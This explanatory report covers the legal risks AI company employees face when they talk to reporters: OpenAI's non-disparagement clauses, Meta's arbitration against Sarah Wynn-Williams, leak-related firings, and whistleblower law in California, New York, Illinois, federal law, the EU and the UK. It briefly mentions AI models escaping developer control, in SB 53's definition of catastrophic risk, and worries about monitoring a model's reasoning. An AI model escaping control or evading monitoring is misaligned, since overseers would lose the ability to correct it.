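A lawyer could not have confidently told him the threat was empty. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider repeated. But in January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court had upheld, in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, terms that cost former partners their deferred payments if they competed with the firm. Many companies write their equity terms under Delaware law, and most employees would not risk that much money on whether a court would treat a requirement to stay silent the same way.

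### The retreat

Sam Altman apologised the day after the first story. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The documents of 22 May cast doubt on the second claim, because Altman had signed papers containing the equity terms on 10 April 2023. Gizmodo took this as a sign that he did know, but chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he understood the terms he approved. Todor Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In a court declaration filed with the brief, he accused Altman of lying to staff about his part in the practice (Fortune, 2025).

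On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the clause. The exceptions were people whose agreement also barred OpenAI from criticising them. In June the company said former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff.

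OpenAI's retreat left a large group of potential sources free to criticize the company. By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left over several months, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024). OpenAI's NDAs stayed in force, however, so a former researcher could tell a reporter that the company was careless but could not safely hand over the test schedule that would prove it.

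In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC had announced no action against OpenAI by the end of 2025.

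Anthropic admitted to a milder version of the practice. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause against anyone raising safety concerns. That promise does not cover criticism on other subjects, such as how the company treats its staff, so the clause still restricts such criticism by anyone Anthropic has not released from it.

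Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter in June 2024 asking companies not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed". Google declined to comment on the letter. No frontier company is known to have accepted the request in full. The reason is that an employee who decides for herself that the internal process has failed could be right that the company skipped a test, but she could also publish details that help a competitor or a weapon-maker.

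### What a court will enforce

A non-disclosure agreement stops covering a fact once it becomes public by some other route, but a non-disparagement clause can still forbid criticism based on that fact. Truth is a defence to defamation but not to breach of contract.

The First Amendment usually does not protect someone who breaks an agreement to keep quiet. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar him from suing over the broken promise, partly because the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves. Courts apply similar reasoning to employees who sign confidentiality agreements.

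A judge can still refuse to enforce a contract when the public interest clearly outweighs the company's interest in enforcing it. The public-interest argument is strongest when the contract would hide a crime or keep someone from talking to the authorities, and much weaker when an employee has told a reporter about lawful conduct.

California sets firmer limits. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee out of his profession. State law also prohibits exit agreements that stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it does not restrict whom they tell. Legal protection for the researcher in the earlier example, who told a reporter that her company had skipped a promised safety test, might therefore depend on where the company made the promise. SB 53 requires large frontier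 developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping the test could be illegal if the company promised it in its framework, but probably not if an executive promised it in an interview.

Federal law protects conversations with the government more clearly than conversations with the press. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee the form had stopped from speaking. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. Monolith was privately held, so being private would not by itself have exempted OpenAI from the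 rule.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a similar immunity to people who reveal trade secrets. They can disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a reporter, even in confidence.

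| Company's claim against the researcher | If she tells the SEC about a possible securities violation | If she tells a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an NDA | Rule 21F-17 bars the company from enforcing it | Enforceable, unless public policy or state law protects the disclosure |
| Breach of a non-disparagement clause | Rule 21F-17 bars the company from enforcing it | Enforceable, with an exception in California for unlawful workplace acts |
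| Theft of trade secrets | Immune if she tells the SEC in confidence | No immunity |

A company might lose a trade secret claim against an employee who talked to a reporter, because it would have to show that the information had economic value because competitors did not know it. That is easy to show for the method behind a new model, but harder for the fact that the company skipped a test, which is mainly embarrassing. Even so, defending herself could cost the employee more than she earns in a year, and laws against retaliation may not cover talking to the press.

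### Can a company sue the reporter?

A company can accuse a reporter of interfering with a source's contract even though the reporter never signed it. To win, the company must usually show that the reporter knew about the contract and deliberately caused the source to break it, and that the breach caused the company a loss.

In 1995 CBS held back a *60 Minutes* interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, for fear of a lawsuit over his confidentiality agreement. Wigand had told the programme that the company knew more about the dangers of its products than it admitted. CBS's lawyers warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for interfering with the agreement and that the damages could run to billions of dollars. The risk was greater than usual because CBS had paid Wigand as a consultant on an earlier story and had agreed to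 cover his costs if someone sued him for libel.

On 12 November 1995 CBS broadcast a version without Wigand's interview. CBS was being sold to Westinghouse when it made that decision, which gave its executives another reason to avoid a huge lawsuit. It ran the interview on 4 February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published his testimony from a lawsuit by the state of Mississippi. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand but never sued CBS, and it dropped its case against him as part of the tobacco industry's 1997 settlement with the states. The threat of an interference claim can stop a broadcast even if nobody files the claim.

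In *Jenni Rivera Enterprises v. Latin World Entertainment* (2019), a singer's former manager had broken an NDA to help make a television series about her. A California appeals court let a claim of interference with the contract proceed against the producers, who had worked with him after learning of the NDA. It dismissed the claim against Univision, which had only broadcast the series. A reporter who works with a source for months looks more like the producers than the broadcaster, although she can argue that asking questions is ordinary newsgathering. Paying the source or promising to cover the source's legal costs would strengthen the case against the reporter.

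The Supreme Court's main ruling on leaked material is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, in which one talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. Frederick Vopper, a radio host, played the tape on his show. The Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected him because he had no part in the recording, obtained the tape lawfully and broadcast something of public concern.

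*Bartnicki* protects an outlet that receives an internal AI safety report, even if the source broke the law by taking it. But two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the callers in that case had been discussing violence, so they might not have protected the broadcast of a more ordinary secret. The Court also expressly left open whether the same protection applies to trade secrets.

Lower courts have filled part of that gap. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, although she thought Ford would probably prove that the publisher had violated trade secret law. In 2003 the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction against people who had posted code for copying DVDs, because the code itself was not a matter of public concern. A report on how a model behaved in a safety test resembles the Ford documents,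 while the model's weights or training code would resemble the DVD code.

A reporter does not lose the protection just by asking for a document. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic Party's suit against WikiLeaks over emails that Russian hackers had stolen, reasoning that a publisher may request stolen documents as long as it does not take part in the theft. A reporter can therefore ask the researcher for the test schedule, but she should not tell the researcher how to get past the company's access controls.

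### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams shows how a company can respond when a former employee speaks publicly despite a non-disparagement clause. Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy at Facebook, signed a separation agreement when the company dismissed her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, published on 11 March 2025, accused executives of misconduct and of trying to please the Chinese government. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations about its executives.

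Meta filed an emergency claim with a private arbitrator, as the agreement allowed. One day after publication, the arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, stop making disparaging statements, and stop distributing the book as far as she could control it. The arbitrator did not decide whether anything in the book was false. The rule against prior restraint did not protect her, because a private tribunal was enforcing a promise she had made.

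The order did not bind her publisher, Macmillan, which had no agreement with Meta. Macmillan kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller, partly because of the dispute. In April 2025, Wynn-Williams told a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley that Meta's Llama models had helped Chinese AI developers. Meta called her testimony false.

In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Meta was seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of her agreement with the company and pushing her towards bankruptcy. Meta said she had entered the agreement voluntarily and had not yet had to pay anything. The arbitration was still open in late 2025.

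Reporters could still quote the book, but they could not freely ask its author the follow-up questions they needed to test her allegations. The order also prevented Wynn-Williams from defending her account when Meta disputed it.

### Dismissals over information

A current employee who talks to reporters risks being fired before a judge considers her contract. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Izmailov has said little in public about the dismissal.

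Aschenbrenner says he shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers, after removing sensitive details. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI had already reprimanded him for giving the board his memo on the company's weak security, and then looked for a reason to fire him. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. OpenAI disputes parts of this account. Both sides agree that he shared a document but disagree on whether it was confidential.

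OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026 after an investigation that reportedly began with a press article, although the firings did not concern a proven leak to the press, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal's reporting. On 1 September, The Information had described a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model that raised worries about whether people could still monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace it.

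OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the team found the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs.

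OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information and called its investigation "thorough", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company did not specify which information or rules were involved. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they deny being The Information's source.

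Each of them also gave a different reason for the dismissal, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, said the company gave him its complaint about his dealings with METR orally, not in writing. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting work and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers wrote in their joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, ABC News reported.

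Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might classify a general description of a monitoring problem as sensitive, while a safety researcher might think it harmless once the technical details were removed. Outsiders cannot judge the accounts without seeing the messages, some of which no longer exist.

OpenAI also had grounds to worry about espionage. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, and authorities arrested a Saudi engineer who worked for the company. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had been raising concerns about the company's security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. These problems give OpenAI reason to investigate leaks, although a planted recording device is a different problem from a researcher talking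 to a safety expert.

The dismissals could still deter people from talking to reporters. OpenAI's search for one leak led it to conversations with somebody else, so an employee who spoke to a reporter about working conditions could lose her job over an article she had nothing to do with. OpenAI's case against the three included the use of disappearing messages, a common precaution for confidential sources. Because OpenAI did not say which rule they had broken, their former colleagues cannot tell which conversations are safe.

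Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Congress learned of those warnings from the press; according to Constantin, OpenAI had not mentioned them in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

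### How companies look for leakers

Companies can also look for leakers without searching phones. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff were using a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of news stories. They gave it a published article, and it searched internal documents, emails and Slack messages for files containing the same information. It then suggested who had had access to those files. This method identifies everyone who could have leaked the information, which may include many people who did not.

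Companies can reduce the number of possible leakers by telling fewer people about sensitive work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared to know about it. OpenAI wanted to protect its technology from foreign spies and competitors, but the rule also makes leaks to reporters easier to trace. If only eight people knew that a company had skipped a test, the company would have eight people to investigate after a reporter published the fact.

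Elon Musk has said that Tesla once sent its staff emails that looked identical but had slightly different spacing between sentences, so that a leaked copy would reveal its recipient. He has not said whether xAI does the same. A newspaper that prints such an email word for word could expose its source without naming her, so careful reporters often paraphrase documents instead of publishing them.

Some companies also publicize firings over leaks. In February 2025, Meta confirmed to The Verge that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and said it expected to fire more. Meta did not say how it had found them or what they had shared.

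Employers in California generally cannot demand access to private messages in an employee's personal accounts unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A suspected leak of confidential information would often qualify. Most American employees also have no contract requiring a reason for dismissal, so a company can usually fire someone it suspects of talking to a reporter without having to prove it.

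## When is an AI employee who goes to the press protected by law?

Most whistleblower laws protect an employee who reports wrongdoing to the employer or to a government agency, but few protect one who tells a reporter. None of the American laws written for frontier AI companies covers disclosures to the press. The European Union and the United Kingdom protect some disclosures to the press, usually when the employee has already tried an official channel or had a good reason to avoid it.

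A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. A staff safety researcher and a contractor who tests models each learn that the company skipped a test required by its published safety framework. Each tells a reporter before telling anyone else. The company finds out, fires the researcher and cancels the contractor's contract.

### California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and added whistleblower rules for frontier AI developers to California's Labor Code. The main rules protect "covered employees", whom *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss, and a loss of control over a model that results in injury.

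The researcher fits this definition, but its limits are unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the protections are too weak as written, but that the state could make up for this by interpreting them generously.

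A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

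- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to 49 people would not count. Neither would a cyberattack of any size that a person directs a model to carry out.

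A large developer that ignores its own published framework violates SB 53, so the researcher does not need to show a catastrophic risk. But her protection also depends on whom she told. Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, covers an employee who goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list reporters or outside evaluators such as METR.

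Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that something is wrong to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to win a retaliation case. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

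The remedies are fairly strong for someone who reports to a recipient on the list. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

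None of this helps the researcher, because she went to a reporter. If she wrote to the attorney general a week later, SB 53 would protect the letter, but the company could argue that it dismissed her for the leak, which would count as an independent reason.

An older law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. It matters more now that SB 53 has made safety frameworks binding, because breaking one can be a violation of law. An accountant who noticed the skipped test could report it under this section, although she is not a covered employee under SB 53. Section 1102.5 does not protect disclosures to reporters either.

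The contractor has even less protection. Both rules cover only employees, so the company could cancel his contract even if he had gone straight to the attorney general. This is a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and attack them to find flaws. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that he was really an employee. California law would help, because in most occupations it presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

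### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. The legislature removed that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the act now has no whistleblower terms.

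Workers in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law. It covers many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. But section 740 protects only reports to a supervisor or a public body, so it would not protect either source in the example for going to a reporter first.

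Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act. Its whistleblower section copies most of California's, including the definition of a covered employee, and adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports. The two states' provisions on internal reporting channels are nearly identical, including the monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as an advance on California's.

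Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has a whistleblower section but leaves out the remedies. The section does not mention legal fees, injunctions or the burden of proof, and another section rules out private lawsuits under the act. The list of violations for which the attorney general can seek penalties does not include retaliation. A covered employee who lost her job would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does not cover disclosures to the press.

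### Federal law

The leading federal decision on leaks to the press is the Ninth Circuit's *Tides v. Boeing Co.* (2011). Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. In early 2007 they began complaining to managers about pressure to rate those controls as effective. When a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter called them in April, they did not reply at first because they hoped to solve the problem internally. Neumann talked to her in late May, after she came to his home. Tides sent her emails and internal documents in July, after a bad performance review, and the newspaper published its story that month. Boeing had been monitoring both men's computers and fired them in the autumn for releasing information without permission.

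The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It also protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or regulators, and in one case auditors argued that telling a newspaper can do this. The court rejected this reading because it would protect disclosures to almost anyone and make the act's list of recipients meaningless.

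That is a sound reading of the text, but the auditors were right that information given to the press can reach the government. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, for example, repeated a claim from a Reuters story. The auditors' earlier complaints to their managers did not protect them either, because Boeing said it fired them for the leak.

The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger awards than Sarbanes-Oxley, but it does not protect an employee who goes only to the press. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

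Government employees have much broader rights. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of a legal violation or of a substantial and specific danger to the public, whoever receives it, unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids the disclosure. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, lost his job for telling a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015. A federal employee who tests AI models could tell a reporter about a dangerous one, but could not reveal the developer's trade secrets, because a criminal statute forbids it. A researcher at the company who described the same danger would not have this protection.

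Labour law protects some conversations with reporters. Under the National Labor Relations Act, private-sector employees can act together to improve their working conditions, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this can include appeals to people outside the workplace. But employees who attack the company's product can lose that protection. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute.

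The act would therefore protect only part of what a typical AI source says. Members of OpenAI's safety team told the Washington Post that they had felt pressured to rush testing of GPT-4o. Colleagues who complained together about their workload would have a good claim to protection, but a researcher who said the model was unsafe probably would not. The act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors.

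California's Labor Code goes a little further. Section 232.5 bars employers from punishing an employee, even one acting alone, for disclosing information about working conditions, and it does not limit whom the employee can tell. It does not cover trade secrets or other proprietary information, so the researcher could safely tell a reporter about her hours but probably not about the skipped test.

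**The AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would be the first federal whistleblower law for AI. Senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could therefore report a serious risk that breaks no law.

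According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports made to the employer, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could go to the Labor Department or to federal court. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to a Senate committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1792*.

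Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues wrote in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026) that the bill already has most of what such a law needs. But they warned that it could still leave out evaluators whom companies contract to test frontier models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because the duty to follow a published safety framework comes from state law. The bill also would not help either source in the example, because it does not list the press among the recipients of protected reports.

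### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects more people than American law does. It covers employees, the self-employed, job applicants, former staff, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives of the whistleblower who might face retaliation. To qualify, a person must have learned of a breach of EU law through work and have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it complies with the rule's wording.

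The EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Article 87 of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to people who report infringements. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, so skipping a required evaluation could be a breach. Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the directive for AI insiders, say it is unclear whether the protection extends to risks from models that a company uses only internally.

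Under Article 15, a person who makes information public keeps the directive's protection in any of these situations:

- She has reported the breach to the authorities, either directly or after reporting it internally, and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
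- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that they are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence.

Complaining only to the company is not enough, even if the company does nothing. The Article 15 conditions do not apply where a country has its own rules protecting people who speak directly to the press. Sweden, for example, protects press sources in its constitution, though more strongly in the public sector than in private companies.

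Suppose the researcher and the contractor work in Paris under French contracts. The directive covers both, but they went to a reporter first, so they need one of the two exceptions. The danger exception depends on what the test was for and what the company planned to do next. If the company was about to publish the weights of a model that it had not tested for help with biological weapons, the danger would be imminent and irreversible, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The danger would be neither imminent nor irreversible if the company had only postponed a routine test.

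The other exception is becoming harder to use as the official route improves. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, started enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also runs an online reporting tool. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the tool is open to anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models. Users can report anonymously in any EU language, upload documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Someone who ignored this tool would have trouble arguing that the authorities were unlikely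 to act.

If the two sources had used the tool first, they could have gone to the press with legal protection after three months without an adequate response, or after six if the case justified the longer period. The company could have released the untested model in that time.

A source who meets the conditions of Article 15 gets much stronger protection than any American law offers for talking to the press. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If she then suffers at work, a court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Article 24 prevents companies from removing these rights by contract, including through an arbitration clause like the one Meta used against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

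Some countries apply these rules better than others. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found weaknesses in several national laws, and note that many countries treat public disclosure as a last resort. It is also uncertain whether a source who talks to a reporter has made a public disclosure if no story appears.

The directive offers little protection to staff in San Francisco. The AI Office will accept their reports, but according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. American law may not protect these reports either. The only outside recipients SB 53 lists are California's attorney general and federal authorities, and it is unclear whether a "government agency" in section 1102.5 can be a foreign one.

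### The United Kingdom

British law is the most open to disclosures about lawful but dangerous conduct. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker's disclosure can qualify if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The legal obligation can come from any country's law, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London could rely on a breach of California's SB 53.

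To keep her protection when she tells a reporter, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. Under section 43G, she must also meet one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to it or to an official regulator.
- No official regulator covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if she reports to it.
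- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or to a regulator.

To decide whether an employee acted reasonably, a tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, and whether it is continuing. If she had reported it before, the tribunal also considers how the employer or regulator responded. Section 43H removes the extra condition when the failure is "exceptionally serious", but the disclosure must still be reasonable.

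The third condition has no waiting period, so a researcher could email her manager in the morning and call a reporter that afternoon. A tribunal might, however, find it unreasonable to give the company so little time. The researcher in the example did not email her manager first, so she would have to show that she feared punishment, that the company was likely to hide the evidence, or that the failure was exceptionally serious. Skipping a test of whether a model helps people make weapons might be serious enough.

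British rules also cover agency workers and many contractors, though a consultant with several clients might fall outside the statutory definition of a worker. Any agreement between a worker and an employer is void as far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the company could not use an NDA against a source who met the conditions. An employee dismissed for making a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal with no cap on compensation.

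Canada gives the two sources less protection. Its Criminal Code makes it an offence to punish employees for reporting a crime to law enforcement, but this would not cover a call to a reporter.

### Who keeps a remedy

The table applies each law to the researcher and the contractor, who both went to a reporter first. It assumes that they work where that law applies and that the company would have kept them on if not for the leak.

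| Law | Staff researcher | Contractor | Who they could safely have told instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and section 1102.5 | No remedy | No remedy | Researcher: attorney general, federal authority or manager. Contractor: nobody, unless a court treats him as an employee |
| New York, section 740 | No remedy | No remedy | Supervisor or public body |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | No remedy | No remedy | Researcher: state or federal authority, or manager. SB 315 does not cover the contractor |
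| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No remedy | No remedy | Federal agency, Congress or supervisor, but only about fraud at a listed company |
| National Labor Relations Act | Only for joint complaints about working conditions | No remedy | Not limited by recipient |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | No remedy | No remedy | Employer, regulator, Justice Department or Congress |
| EU directive | Remedy if an Article 15 exception applies | Same | Employer or authorities; the press if the authorities fail to act in time |
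| United Kingdom | Remedy if section 43G or 43H applies | Same, if he counts as a worker | Employer or regulator; the press afterwards, if reasonable |

### Should sources have to tell officials first?

Legislators have good reasons to steer whistleblowers towards officials. In the Boeing case, the court cited a Senate committee that wanted to protect reports to people with the authority to fix the problem. A state attorney general can order a company to hand over its test log. Officials can also keep secrets. Under the EU directive, authorities may use a trade secret from a report only as needed to follow it up, which matters if the log describes how a model helped to design a weapon. A false accusation also does less harm in a confidential inquiry than in a newspaper.

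This argument assumes that some official has the power to act. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter objected that many AI risks were not yet regulated, so laws that protect reports of illegal activity would not cover employees who warned about them. For example, OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o may have broken a promise, but the promise was voluntary, so an employee who reported the rush could not have pointed to a violation of law.

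SB 53 partly addresses this objection by making safety frameworks binding and by protecting reports of catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken the law. But protecting a report does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The state's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour.

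The signatories wanted employees to be free to warn the public until there was an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Once such a process existed, they accepted that employees should use it before going public.

California's process does not meet that standard, because the company runs the internal channel, only covered employees have a right to use it, and no independent organisation takes part. The AI Office's tool comes closer for risks that the AI Act regulates, because it is anonymous, open to contractors and connected to a regulator with enforcement powers. The signatories' case for going to the press is therefore stronger for an employee in San Francisco than for one in Paris, although the law protects the employee in San Francisco less.

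Britain's approach suits AI better than a fixed list of recipients, because it covers dangers that break no law and allows for cases where the official route would fail. But the source has to decide whether to call the reporter without knowing whether a tribunal will find that she acted reasonably, and she may be out of work for a year or more before it rules.

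## Can a company or a government find out who talked to a reporter?

A company or the government can often find out who talked to a reporter without the reporter's help, because phone companies, email providers, advocacy groups and the source's own employer keep records of who contacted whom. American law protects a reporter's own notes fairly well against private companies. It gives less protection to records held by others, and it offers little protection against federal prosecutors. Whistleblower laws help a source once her employer knows that she spoke.

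### Where the records are

An employer can search its own systems without a court's permission, as OpenAI did in its leak investigations. To see anyone else's records, it has to file a lawsuit, usually against the unnamed leaker. Prosecutors can seek records through a grand jury, a panel that decides in secret whether to bring charges, or ask a judge for a search warrant.

| Who holds the records | What they can reveal | Who can demand them | Main protection in the United States |
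|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter | Notes, messages, testimony | Companies and prosecutors | State shield laws; a qualified privilege in most federal courts |
| Phone or email provider | Who contacted whom, and when | Companies and prosecutors; only prosecutors can get the contents of emails | Stored Communications Act |
| Advocacy group that spoke to the source | Emails, interview notes, lists of donors | Companies and prosecutors | Limits on burdensome subpoenas; right of association |
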